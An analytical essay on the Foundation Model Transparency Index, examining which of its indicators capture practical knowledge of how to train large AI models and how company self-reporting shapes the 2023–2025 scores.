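# What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures about undisclosed training knowledge

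## The index and the question of missing training knowledge

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard for the companies that build large AI models. Researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and, more recently, Berkeley compile it. They score developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each company tells the public, including where it got its training data, how much computing it used and what it forbids its customers to do. Each satisfactory disclosure earns one point. Three editions have appeared, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, and in two of them the average company earned less than half of the points.

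Companies score lowest on transparency about how they make their models. Knowledge of how to train these models may no longer be public, but the scores alone do not establish this, partly because of how companies build the models and partly because of what the index was designed to measure.

### How a company builds a foundation model

A foundation model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama, is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that many others then adapt to their own uses. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), the paper that launched the index, stresses that building such a model takes immense amounts of data and computation, while adapting a finished one may take no more than a typed instruction. A few companies therefore build the prominent models, and thousands of others use them.

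Developers of language models can get training text by crawling the web, downloading public datasets, licensing archives from publishers, reusing what customers typed into their products, paying people to write examples, or generating synthetic text with another model. Most of this text needs processing before use, so engineers remove duplicates and junk, filter harmful material and adjust the mix of languages and subjects. In *What Carries Forward?*, a review of earlier experiments, Islam and Zaman (2026) point out that removing duplicates makes a model less likely to reproduce its training text, and that the age, composition and filtering of the data affect performance, in some cases even after later fine-tuning. If a developer says only that its source was Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, outsiders still do not know which pages it kept or how it cleaned them.

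The next step is pretraining, the first large pass over the text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. After every batch, the training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 1.2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations).

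A pretrained model continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers train it to do so in post-training, when they fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or program grades the attempts, and training makes the behavior that earned high grades more likely.

Few companies disclose what each step of developing a model costs. The material collected for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes IBM's breakdown for a small model, Granite 3 8B. IBM spent an estimated $10 million: $4 million on data processing, $2 million on the search for good training settings, $2 million on the final pretraining run that produced the base model, and $2 million on post-training and its experiments. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses,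 reported a very different split, with about $6 million of its $7–8 million going to compute. Two cases are too few to generalize about the industry, but IBM's figures show that preparing data and finding good training settings can cost more than the final pretraining run.

### Why companies stopped publishing the details

Developers generally used to report a model's size and architecture. The usual example of a departure from this practice is OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which left out nearly everything another team would want to know. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI stated in the report that it would give no further details about the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, dataset construction or the training method.

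In 2023, companies commonly defended such silence by arguing that the information was proprietary, that releasing it would weaken their market position, or that releasing it could endanger society. By 2025 the index team could quote companies' reasons for not answering particular questions. Google argued that publishing a FLOP count alongside the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the data would help competitors and attackers piece together its approach. Anthropic's entry repeats one stock sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 questions. Wan and colleagues add copyright litigation as a motive that companies are less likely to volunteer. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

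The index gives a company zero for an undisclosed item, whatever the reason for the omission. A company that keeps its architecture secret presumably believes a rival could use it. A company that won't name the books in its training data may be hiding a legal liability, even if a rival might gain little skill from knowing the titles. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that some companies have never considered whether to disclose certain items.

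### What the index is for and how it works

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models created the index with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the MIT Media Lab and a technology policy centre at Princeton. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an advisory board that includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu helps with its design and presentation.

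The index is meant to serve the public. Stanford HAI's launch announcement, *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, focused on academics who rely on commercial models for research, policymakers who must write rules for them, and consumers who want to understand a model's limits or seek redress for harm. The founding paper draws a parallel with social media, where companies said little about how they moderated content and shared user data, and the public learned of the damage late. Bommasani and colleagues expected the index to put pressure on laggards through a public ranking, give staff inside the companies a concrete list to argue from, and give lawmakers precise definitions to borrow. Some of this happened, as the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress both drew on the index.

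The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a composite index, a single score made by adding up many indicators. The best-known composite index is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines several measures of living standards into one figure per country. This method turns a vague idea into a number that people can compare and follow over time. It also loses information, because the index's builders must choose the indicators, decide how much each counts and set the threshold for passing. The Stanford-led team acknowledged these weaknesses from the start, and Nathan Lambert and co-authors are among the outsiders who have criticised the index.

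The 100 questions, called indicators, are grouped into three domains. Upstream indicators cover what went into building the model, such as data, labour, computing and code. Model indicators cover the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and, since 2025, its release. Downstream indicators cover distribution, usage rules and effects on society. The 2025 edition has 34 upstream, 30 model and 36 downstream indicators. The team scores each company on one flagship model, sends the company its provisional scores and hears its objections before publishing.

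For the first edition, the researchers searched public sources themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit their own reports. The 2025 team rewrote most of the indicators and compiled reports for six important companies that had not submitted any.

| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Top score |
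|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 41 | 95 |

The drop after 2024 has several causes, including new questions and a different set of companies, so the last row is not directly comparable with the one above it. Individual companies' scores also vary widely around the mean. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

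Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the latest edition of the index on 9 December 2025. It anticipates a 2026 edition, but none appears to have come out by early December 2026. Two later publications could be mistaken for it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a journal article by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), presents the December 2025 edition again. Islam and Zaman's October 2026 paper is an outside audit that applies 24 of the 2025 indicators to the pretraining of 41 model releases.

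### Facts, recipes and unwritten skill

The upstream results make the worry about lost knowledge seem serious. In 2025 the average company earned 9.2 of the 34 upstream points. Midjourney and the French developer Mistral earned none, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models that probably took the most computing to train disclose the least about it. If the scores measured knowledge, the public would know least about how to build the most advanced systems.

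But an upstream point can stand for very different things. Often it stands for a disclosed fact, such as the number of training tokens, the name of the cloud provider or the tonnes of carbon emitted. A token count has some practical value, since another team can learn from it roughly how much data a model of that kind consumed, but nobody could build the model from that number.

A training recipe is the data, settings, stages and code that another team would use to build a similar model. Two of the 2025 indicators come close to measuring whether a company has disclosed its recipe. One measures whether the company has described its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, and the other whether it has released code that others can use to train and run the model. Only IBM earned the point for code in that edition.

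Islam and Zaman's sample includes 27 releases of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Developers disclosed the size of the training data for 23 of these, but none of the 27 came with training code or a description of the data detailed enough to replicate it. The other 14 releases, which Islam and Zaman class as open-source or reproducible, had both. This contrast is partly built in, because they sorted releases into the two groups partly by whether code and data were available. Even so, the 27 releases show that a developer can publish a model and the size of its training data without explaining how to make either.

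A company can also miss a point on the index when the public loses almost no knowledge. None of the 14 open releases earned the point for stating the mix of languages in the data, and only three earned the one for subject matter. But a team that has the corpus, or the means to rebuild it, can count the languages itself.

Training a model also takes skill that nobody has written down, which scholars often call tacit knowledge. An experienced engineer may sense from the first hours of a run that it will fail, or know which results from small trial models will hold for a large one. IBM could publish the winning settings from its $2 million search in a table, but the judgment about which settings were worth trying, and when to stop looking, is much harder to write down, and some of it may exist only as habit within a team. A scorecard of disclosures cannot measure such skill directly because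 there is no document to score. Even with a full recipe, the extent of this unwritten skill remains uncertain until somebody tries to follow the instructions, which Islam and Zaman, who judged documents, did not attempt.

Practical training knowledge means whatever a competent team would need to know to build a comparable model. It includes useful facts, recipes and unwritten skill, but not money or hardware, because a team could understand every step and still lack the chips. Since the model only has to be comparable, a newcomer does not need Google's exact corpus if other data of similar quality will serve, and it may learn to prepare such data from someone else's publications.

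How much knowledge a missing point represents, if any, depends on the indicator. Some upstream points, such as those for carbon emissions or the pay of data workers, matter a great deal to the public but very little to someone training a model. Others cover information a model builder would want, but one company's failure to disclose it takes little away from public knowledge if another developer has published an equivalent method. The index does not account for this because it scores each company separately. The most serious losses would be techniques that a leading company keeps secret and no one outside has rediscovered, but the index gives these the same zero as any other missing point.

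None of this shows that the index failed at its task, because "The Foundation Model Transparency Index" never claimed to measure know-how. The paper does warn against a related misreading, that a high score proves responsible conduct. It gives the example that, under the 2023 rules, a company that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while a company that paid $20 an hour but didn't disclose it would not.

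## What the indicators ask about data, compute and methods

For every indicator, the index team publishes a short question, notes on what would satisfy it, and a made-up example of a passing answer. IBM's scored transparency report shows these alongside the company's replies. IBM earned all 34 upstream points in 2025, so its replies are the best available example of what a willing company discloses.

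Thirty-eight indicators cover how a model is made, 34 in the upstream domain and four in the model domain's Model Information subdomain. The 2023 edition, by Bommasani and colleagues, had 32 upstream indicators, plus eight on the model's basic properties and the resources needed to run it. The table compares the new subdomains with the closest material in the 2023 edition.

| 2025 subdomain | Indicators | Nearest 2023 material |
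|---|---|---|
| Data Acquisition | 12 | Data sources and augmentation; seven indicators on data labor |
| Data Processing | 3 | Curation, filtering of harmful content, steps to protect privacy and copyright |
| Data Properties | 5 | Data size, data sources, two kinds of outside access to the data |
| Compute | 9 | Seven indicators on hardware, computing and environmental effects |
| Methods | 3 | Training stages, objectives, software frameworks, other dependencies |
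| Other Resources | 2 | None |
| Model Information | 4 | Six indicators on model basics and two on inference |

### Where the data came from

Under the Data Acquisition indicators, a company first states which methods it used from a checklist of common ones, from crawling the web to generating text with a model. It then names its five largest sources for most of these methods and answers one or two further questions about each. A company that crawls the web gives the crawler's name and explains how site owners can opt out. One that trains on customers' data explains how it tells them, and one that licenses data describes how it pays for it. For data it hires people to create, the company discloses the workers' instructions, pay, main countries of work and labor protections. For synthetic data, it names the models that generated the text and states what the data is for.

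In 2023 the team used separate indicators for data laborers' employers, locations, wages and protections. It also asked companies to describe the people whose writing or art was in the data, for example by the share who were professional artists, and to state the data's copyright and license status and whether it contained personal information. No upstream indicator in 2025 requires these facts about the training data as a whole. The 2025 indicators cover synthetic data in more detail than the 2023 notes, which mentioned it only as an example of data augmentation.

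Another team could use some of these answers directly. IBM lists FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline, StarCoderdata, GitHub Clean and the results of its own crawling among its five largest public sources. It also names the five models that wrote its synthetic data, including two versions of Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, and says it used the text to teach reasoning, instruction following, harmlessness and tool use. Another team could download the same public data and run the same Mixtral models, but it would still have to work out which prompts to use and which outputs to keep, because the index team doesn't ask for either.

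The instructions for human annotators might be worth more, because they define what the company considers a good answer and a rival could adapt them almost word for word. But IBM told the index team that it had acquired no new human-generated data, so it earned a perfect upstream score without publishing any annotation guidelines.

### How the company processed and described the data

Three indicators cover how a company processes data between collection and training. For these, the company lists its processing methods, gives the purpose of each, and explains how it carried each one out. The third indicator, data processing techniques, comes closest to engineering detail. Its notes limit it to steps that substantively change the content, so compression and changes of file format generally don't count. The team offers six sample phrases instead of one sample answer, including an in-house tool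 that looks for overlapping runs of words, a FastText classifier (a small, fast program for sorting text) trained on Wikipedia, and a search for the marker strings that test-makers plant in benchmarks.

With answers at that level, another team could choose the same kinds of tools but would not know how strictly to set them, and the settings determine how much text survives and how good it is. IBM gave more detail than the samples require. It removes exact duplicates by comparing digital fingerprints of the documents, then finds near-duplicates by estimating how much their content overlaps. Its quality filter targets documents in which more than 90% of the lines are bullet points, more than 30% of the lines end in an ellipsis, or the ratio of symbols to words exceeds 10%. An engineer could easily copy those three rules. The reply does not include the overlap at which IBM treats two documents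 as duplicates, or the score a document needs from the classifier that rates overall quality.

The reply points to places where a team could learn more. GneissWeb is a collection of about 10 trillion tokens that IBM filtered from FineWeb, and Daijavad (2025), a research scientist at IBM, presented it with an open recipe and a notebook that others can run. According to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the company donated the recipe and its data-processing library to the Linux Foundation, and Common Crawl has since released GneissWeb's annotations. A team could learn far more from these resources than from the reply, but IBM would have earned the same single point on the indicator without them.

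The five Data Properties indicators cover the size of the data, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, third-party access and replicability. For data domain composition, the index team asks which domains the training data cover and in what proportions. In its notes, the team rules out broad labels such as "internet data" and suggests categories like news, code or online shopping, with shares given to one significant figure. In the example answer, an invented company reports 40% social media, 30% code repositories, 20% news, 5% product listings and 5% scientific papers.

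A breakdown like this would give a builder a sensible starting mix if it described the data the model was trained on, but IBM's figures don't. IBM reports 40% finance and business, 10% news and politics, 7% code and so on, but it counts documents before subsampling, when engineers decide to use more of one source and less of another. A team that copied the percentages would therefore reproduce the contents of IBM's collection rather than its training mix. IBM says elsewhere in the same document that experiments on the data mixture took more of its computing than any other activity, but the published percentages don't reflect what those experiments found.

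The data replicability indicator covers whether a company describes its data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate them, which sounds like the most demanding requirement of the five. The notes require only two lists, one of all publicly available training data and one of all training data obtainable from third parties, each saying where the data can be found. The model answer consists of links to the two lists. The team took both requirements from the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, but left out a third, which requires a complete description of all the data, including data that can't be shared.

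With both lists, another team could assemble a large part of the corpus, though it might have to pay for some of it. It could not reconstruct datasets that the company made itself, because the index team requires no information about those for this point. IBM passed with a nine-page list of datasets in its technical report, including some of its own that are not public. This gap in disclosure would be small for many older models, but it is larger for a company that relies heavily on its own synthetic data, because the company may leave out the data that outsiders most need described.

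### How much computing it took

In 2023 a single indicator covered computing, and a company could report either the final run or the whole project as long as it said which. The 2025 team asks for both figures. It also asks for the length of the final run, the number and type of chips used, who provided them, the run's energy use, water use and carbon emissions, and how the company divided its computing among its teams. The water indicator replaced a vaguer 2023 indicator on broader environmental impact.

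The indicator for compute usage including R&D covers all the computing used to build the model, including experiments such as the search for good training settings. Under the indicator's notes, a company should report the total in FLOP to one significant figure and explain how it measured or estimated that figure. The example answer is 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fourteen times the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example answer for the final training run alone.

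This figure would help a newcomer plan. IBM estimates 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP for the final training of its Granite 3.0 8B model and 5.30 × 10²⁴ for the whole Granite 3.0 family, whose models shared most of the experiments. The total is more than nine times the first figure, so a team that planned only for a final run would run out of compute long before it was ready to start one. But the total doesn't show which experiments to run, and the team could easily use as much compute as IBM without finding settings as good.

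IBM's other compute answers satisfy the index but may be of little use to a builder. IBM reports that it trained the 8B model on 768 Nvidia H100 chips over 120 days and used 832,102 chip-hours. Running continuously, 768 chips would use that many chip-hours in about 45 days. The run may have paused, or used fewer chips for part of the time. IBM doesn't explain the difference, which matters to anyone planning a training schedule.

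The environmental figures add nothing for a builder who already has the chip-hours, because IBM calculated them from the chip-hours. It multiplied 832,102 chip-hours by the power each chip draws and an allowance for the data center's overhead to get 757 megawatt-hours. It then multiplied that energy by an average carbon intensity to get 295 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and by the data center's water use per unit of energy to get 2.1 million liters.

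### Methods, staff and cost

The Methods subdomain has only three indicators: whether a company lists the stages of training, describes the objective of each stage, and releases code. Wan and colleagues describe this group as largely unchanged, but the 2023 edition had no point for releasing code. Its indicators covered the names of software frameworks, such as PyTorch, and any other dependencies. Working code is much more useful to a builder than the name of a popular framework.

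A company meets the model objectives indicator if it clearly describes the learning objective of each stage or the nature of the change to the model. Under the notes, it can do so by giving any one of the intent of the stage, the mathematical function that training minimizes, or test results from before and after. In the sample answer, an invented company predicts the next token in pretraining, optimizes for correctness and helpfulness in fine-tuning, uses reinforcement learning to match human preferences, fine-tunes further on specialized data such as legal text, and finally reduces harmful responses.

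Most of that answer would fit a large share of the models released since 2022, so it would tell a competent team almost nothing new. IBM's answer is somewhat better. Its engineers first train on a broad mixture of medium-quality data, then switch to a smaller, carefully chosen mixture with more business material and longer documents. For reinforcement learning, IBM names two techniques: best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the best, and proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. Saving the better data for later is useful advice, but IBM does not say what the two mixtures contain or when to switch.

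Roughly half of the companies that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025 disclosed their stages and objectives. Because a passing answer can be quite general, the other companies may be withholding very little on this point.

Of all the indicators in the set, code access could transfer the most knowledge. It covers whether the developer releases code that third parties can use to train and run the model. Its only note loosens the requirement: "The released code does not need to match the code used internally." In the example answer, the company links to openly licensed training and inference code and says others can use it to replicate the core pipeline.

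The Open Source AI Definition is stricter than the index. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *IBM's Granite and contributions to LF AI & Data*, quotes its requirement for "The complete source code used to train and run the system", with a full specification of how the developer processed the data. IBM earned the index's point with an open-sourced version of its pretraining code, the relevant configuration, and support for its models in public tools for fine-tuning and running them. With these, an outside team could start a training run of the same general design and skip months of software work. The team might not get the modifications that keep a large run fast and stable on IBM's own cluster, because a company can remove those and still earn the point.

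The two indicators under Other Resources were new in 2025. One requires an organization chart with headcounts, and the other requires the cost of building the model. IBM reports that 26% of its model team works on data and tools, 26% on safety and only 5% on model training. This breakdown is useful to anyone deciding whom to hire.

### What companies disclose about the model itself

The 2023 edition gave separate points for the type of input, the type of output, the components, the size and the architecture. The 2025 team combined all five into one indicator on basic properties, and a company that omits any of them gets no point for it. A stricter indicator, on deeper model properties, requires enough detail for an outsider to implement the whole architecture, which a configuration file for a public training library can provide. Of the remaining two indicators, one covers the models from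 which the company derived its own, for instance by fine-tuning or by training on another model's outputs. The other covers the time and computing needed to generate text on stated hardware. IBM reports 25.6 seconds for 128,000 tokens on a single A100 chip.

An outside team could build an identical network from a good description of a model's architecture, but the network would have no learned knowledge until someone trained it. In the 2025 results of Wan and colleagues, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned three of the four points for Model Information but only one of the five for Data Properties. All three release their models' parameters, and nobody can run a downloaded model without knowing its architecture, so they would have gained little by withholding it.

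### Which answers would help someone build a model

The classification below groups the indicators by who would use a passing answer. It is new, as the Stanford-led team does not sort its indicators this way, and a reader could reasonably move several entries. An indicator counts as building knowledge if the answer would mainly help a competent team choose data, design a network or set up training. It counts as serving other public purposes if the answer would mainly help workers, customers, publishers, auditors or people concerned about the environment. It is mixed if the answer would be substantially useful to both groups.

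| Group | Count | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Building knowledge | 13 | Public datasets; synthetic data sources; synthetic data purpose; data processing methods, purpose and techniques; data size; data replicability; model stages; model objectives; code access; basic model properties; deeper model properties |
| Other public purposes | 10 | Crawling; usage data used in training; notice of usage data; licensed data compensation; data laborer practices; external data access; compute provider; energy usage; carbon emissions; water usage |
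| Mixed | 15 | Data acquisition methods; licensed data sources; new human-generated data sources; instructions for data generation; language composition; domain composition; compute for the final run; compute including R&D; development duration; compute hardware; internal compute allocation; organization chart; model cost; model dependencies; benchmarked inference |

Lists of public datasets are grouped with the indicators that help developers because a developer can download the datasets and train on them. Publishers could also use the lists to check whether their own pages are included, but that use is less direct, and the team defined data replicability by what outsiders could rebuild. Customers' data are in the public group because a chatbot's users learn something about their own privacy when they find out that it supplied conversations for training, while a rival with the same information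 still can't obtain the conversations. External data access is also in the public group because one named auditor with access is enough to earn the point, and that doesn't help other developers.

Compute figures are mixed because regulators use them to decide which models need closer supervision and builders use them to set budgets. The organization chart and the division of computing among teams help a newcomer plan and also show how much of its staff and hardware a company devotes to safety. Benchmarked inference is the weakest of the mixed entries because the speed of a finished model is useful to a builder mainly for comparing designs.

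Of the 38 indicators, 13 are mainly about how to build a model, ten are not about that at all, and the rest are mixed. A company could miss all ten in the second group without keeping a useful technique from anyone. None of the 13 is in the Compute subdomain. A zero in that subdomain may be a serious failure of accountability, but by itself it is very weak evidence that the company's training methods are secret.

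The 13 indicators also differ in how useful the disclosed information would be. A team could immediately use code, an architecture file or a list of data with download locations. For most of the other indicators, a passing answer is a description, which narrows the team's choices without settling them.

### What no indicator covers

The 100 indicators omit much of what an engineer would ask a rival about, such as the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate controls how far each batch of data moves the model's parameters, and engineers typically raise it at the start of a run and lower it gradually later. Training can fail if the rate is too high and wastes computing if it is too low. A company that releases its full configuration may disclose the schedule along with its code, but it can earn every point without disclosing it.

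The index team also does not ask what order the model sees its data in, or in what proportions at each stage. IBM volunteered under another heading that it saves its best data for later in training, but another company could pass while disclosing less.

The design of reinforcement learning is a larger omission. A developer has to invent tasks, decide how to grade attempts at them, and keep the model from earning high grades by exploiting flaws in the grader. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning has shifted attention away from pretraining on internet text. Yet their indicators require a company only to name the stage, state a general objective, disclose the sources and purpose of synthetic data and, in the Capabilities subdomain, list the abilities it optimized for in post-training. A company could meet all of these requirements without describing any task or reward.

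The index also omits the results of failed experiments, although knowing them can save a newcomer as much money as knowing a successful method. IBM attributes 37% of its computing to experiments on the data mixture and 17% to the search for training settings, compared with 16% for pretraining. If those shares apply to the Granite 3.0 family's total, the two kinds of experiment used about five times as much computing as the final training of the 8B model. The index records how much computing IBM used for them, but not which mixtures and settings turned out badly, which a rival would want to know.

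The last omission is how engineers rescue a run that goes wrong. Meta published an unusually frank account in *OPT* (2022), a technical report by Susan Zhang, Stephen Roller, Naman Goyal and colleagues. They trained a language model with 175 billion parameters on 992 Nvidia A100 chips over about two months. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts. The model's prediction error also shot up repeatedly, and the team recovered by going back to an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate. It judged which copies were safe to restart from by checking whether internal values had begun to grow out of control. Early in the run, it also tightened the limit on how strongly a single batch could change the parameters, from 1.0 to 0.3. The team tried a simpler optimization algorithm too, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

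OPT is an old model, and later teams have found ways to make such failures less common. But the report shows that a developer can write this kind of knowledge down, and that the run depended on it. A team with the same data, chips and planned schedule would have seen the same spikes in error without knowing what to do about them. Under the 2025 indicators, Meta would have earned a point for disclosing the number and type of chips but none for explaining how it kept the run going.

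## How company self-reporting changes the scores

IBM wrote its own answers for the 2025 index and earned every upstream point. Midjourney and Mistral submitted no answers, so the index team searched for the information itself, and neither company earned any upstream points. These companies probably differ in how much they are willing to publish, but they also went through different procedures. Readers need to know how much of a low upstream score comes from the procedure before treating it as evidence of missing knowledge.

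### Three ways of gathering the information

For the 2023 edition, Bommasani and colleagues gathered all the information themselves, using only what the companies had made public by 15 September 2023. They compiled a basic set of documents for each company and then ran a structured search for every indicator. A company could not earn a point by giving the team new information.

In 2024, instead of searching for the information itself, the team asked 19 companies to answer the 100 indicators in a report. Fourteen did so, and the team did not score the other five (01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI). Bommasani and colleagues explained that their earlier searches might have missed information scattered across the web, and that they often had to judge whether a vague passage answered the question. Searching also took a lot of work. Above all, a company writing its own report could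 include facts it had never published, and the team would then make the report public.

The team acknowledged that the new method had drawbacks. In 2023 the researchers had sometimes found a passage that satisfied an indicator even though the company didn't think it had disclosed the information. In 2024 a company that overlooked such a passage lost the point. Companies also chose their own flagship models that year. The team asked them to consider resources spent, capabilities and effect on society, but it could not see enough of their operations to check their choices. A company could therefore have submitted the model it had documented best.

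Participation fell in 2025. The team approached 23 companies, and only seven agreed to prepare reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. All seven had also done so in 2024. The team used public sources to compile reports for six others it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Anthropic and Mistral had written their own reports in 2024.

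Ten companies received no scores. Wan and colleagues name nine of them. Zhipu AI and Stability AI never replied, while 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers in 2025 all sell to businesses. The index average does not show how much the unscored companies publish about their training, which could be a great deal or nothing at all.

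| Edition | Who compiled the answers | Companies approached | Companies scored | Could unpublished facts earn points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | The index team | 10 | 10 | No |
| 2024 | The companies | 19 | 14 | Yes |
| 2025 | The companies (7) and the index team (6) | 23 | 13 | Yes |

### What companies disclosed for the first time in 2024

The 2024 results support the team's case for self-reporting. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the mean score by 14.2 points, from about 44 to 58. New information accounted for roughly half the points that AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha each earned. Every company disclosed something new, though OpenAI added only that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate.

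These figures are also the best available measure of how self-reporting affects a score, because they compare the same companies on the same indicators with and without the facts the companies volunteered. They may overstate the effect somewhat, since a company might have published some of those facts anyway.

Much of the new information was of little use to anyone building a model. The largest share concerned data labor, mainly because several companies clarified that they had not used any. Aleph Alpha said it employed all its data workers itself, in Germany and under German labor law.

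Companies also disclosed much more about compute. Six disclosed for the first time how much they had used. Four gave the duration of training, four the energy used, three the hardware, three the hardware's owner, and two the carbon emissions. A model builder could use some of these figures, mainly for budgeting.

### The gap between company-prepared and team-prepared reports

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports scored 54.1 on average, while the six whose reports the Index team prepared scored 25.0. The difference was greatest in the upstream domain, where the second group earned only about a quarter as many points as the first. It earned 57% as many in the model domain and 51% as many in the downstream domain. Wan and colleagues describe these three percentages as shares of the available indicators, but they match the published totals only as ratios between the two groups.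 These ratios imply upstream averages of about 14 points for company-prepared reports and 3.5 for team-prepared ones.

Wan and colleagues also counted the indicators on which only company-prepared reports earned a point. These included 20 of the 34 upstream indicators (59%), compared with 17% of the model indicators and 22% of the downstream ones. They attribute this mainly to companies disclosing information in their reports that outsiders could not have found. For example, a company is unlikely to publish an organization chart with headcounts until someone asks for it.

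This explanation is sound for some companies, but three of those that wrote their own reports account for most of the gap: IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Without them, the gap falls from 29 points to 11.5, because the other four companies that wrote their own reports averaged 36.5. Anthropic, which had a team-prepared report, scored 46, higher than any of those four. No company other than IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs earned a point on at least eight of the 20 upstream indicators mentioned above. These eight cover the computing used in the final run, the computing used in the whole project, energy, water, cost, the organization chart, licensed data sources and code.

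The published subdomain scores allow the same comparison for data and compute. Data Acquisition, Data Properties and Compute together contain 26 of the 34 upstream indicators.

| Average points | All seven company-prepared reports | Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI only | Six team-prepared reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score (100) | 54.1 | 36.5 | 25.0 |
| Data Acquisition, Data Properties and Compute (26) | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
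| Compute alone (9) | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored no better on compute, on average, than the companies that submitted nothing. DeepSeek, whose report the index team prepared, earned four of the nine compute points, more than any of those four companies. It earned them because it had disclosed how long the final training run took, what hardware it used, who provided the hardware and how it divided its computing among its teams.

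Setting aside the three top scorers does not isolate the effect of self-reporting, because they may be the companies that made the most use of it, as Writer and AI21 Labs did in 2024. But the comparison does show that filling in the form does not by itself raise a company's upstream score. The form helps companies that are already willing to disclose. A company determined to keep its data and computing secret can fill it in and still score close to zero.

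Self-reporting also affects how to interpret a zero. Amazon acknowledged in its own report that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30, so someone at each company considered those questions and declined to answer. A zero for Midjourney could mean that it refused or that it never looked at the question. A considered refusal is better evidence that a company has information and is withholding it.

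### A test on six indicators

Wan and colleagues recognized that companies unwilling to write a report might also be less open in general. To separate this from the effect of self-reporting, they picked six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something the team could have found itself, so who writes the report should make little difference to the score. The indicators cover training code, model weights, a change log, terms of use, documentation for responsible use, and access to the intermediate tokens a model generates before its answer. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5.

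The result suggests that part of the overall gap reflects a difference in openness. Companies with team-prepared reports earned 76% as many points as the rest on the six indicators, but only 46% as many on the whole index. The difference between those percentages is not necessarily the effect of self-reporting.

The test is too small for that calculation. All 13 companies earned the points for a change log and terms of use, so these two indicators only make the groups look more alike. Without them, the seven companies with their own reports average 2.6 out of four and the other six average 1.5, so the second group's average falls from 76% to 58% of the first's. Only IBM earned the point for code. Open weights also differ little between the groups, with three of the seven companies releasing them and two of the other six.

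Most of the difference therefore comes from the last two indicators, on documentation and intermediate tokens. The published averages imply that all seven companies with their own reports earned both points, while the other six earned seven of a possible 12. Without IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the first group's average on the six indicators falls to 4.25, less than one point above 3.5.

Only one of the six indicators, code access, is upstream, and the evidence for it comes from a single company. The test therefore suggests that the companies that declined to report were somewhat less open about finished models, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they are more secretive about data, compute or training methods.

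### How much companies gain by responding

The response round, in which companies can object to their provisional scores, has had a growing effect on final scores. All ten companies replied in 2023, and eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each. Bommasani and colleagues rejected most of the objections, and the eight gained only 1.25 points on average. Many of the exchanges revealed misunderstandings about what an indicator meant. The companies could cite only information that had been public before the September cutoff, so they had little to add.

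By 2024 the exchange with companies lasted several weeks and included emails and video meetings, in which companies could also disclose new facts. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on 18.9 indicators on average, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points from 47 to 66. A few of the changes came from the team making its scoring more consistent.

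Wan and colleagues do not say which companies the average increase of 9.71 points covers. Because scores are whole numbers, it cannot be an average over all 13 companies, but it fits a total increase of 68 points across seven. If those seven are the companies that wrote their own reports, their mean score rose from about 44 to 54 after the team's initial scoring.

A company that sees exactly why an answer failed can often fix it with one sentence, if someone has the information and permission to release it. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the need to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing anything was a serious obstacle in 2024, especially at large companies. Some companies did not have the requested information and would have had to spend money to produce it.

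The response round works well as an accountability tool because it gets companies to publish facts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. But it makes the score a less exact measure of secrecy. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on the effort companies put in. A company may miss a point because it deliberately protected a technique or just because nobody answered an email.

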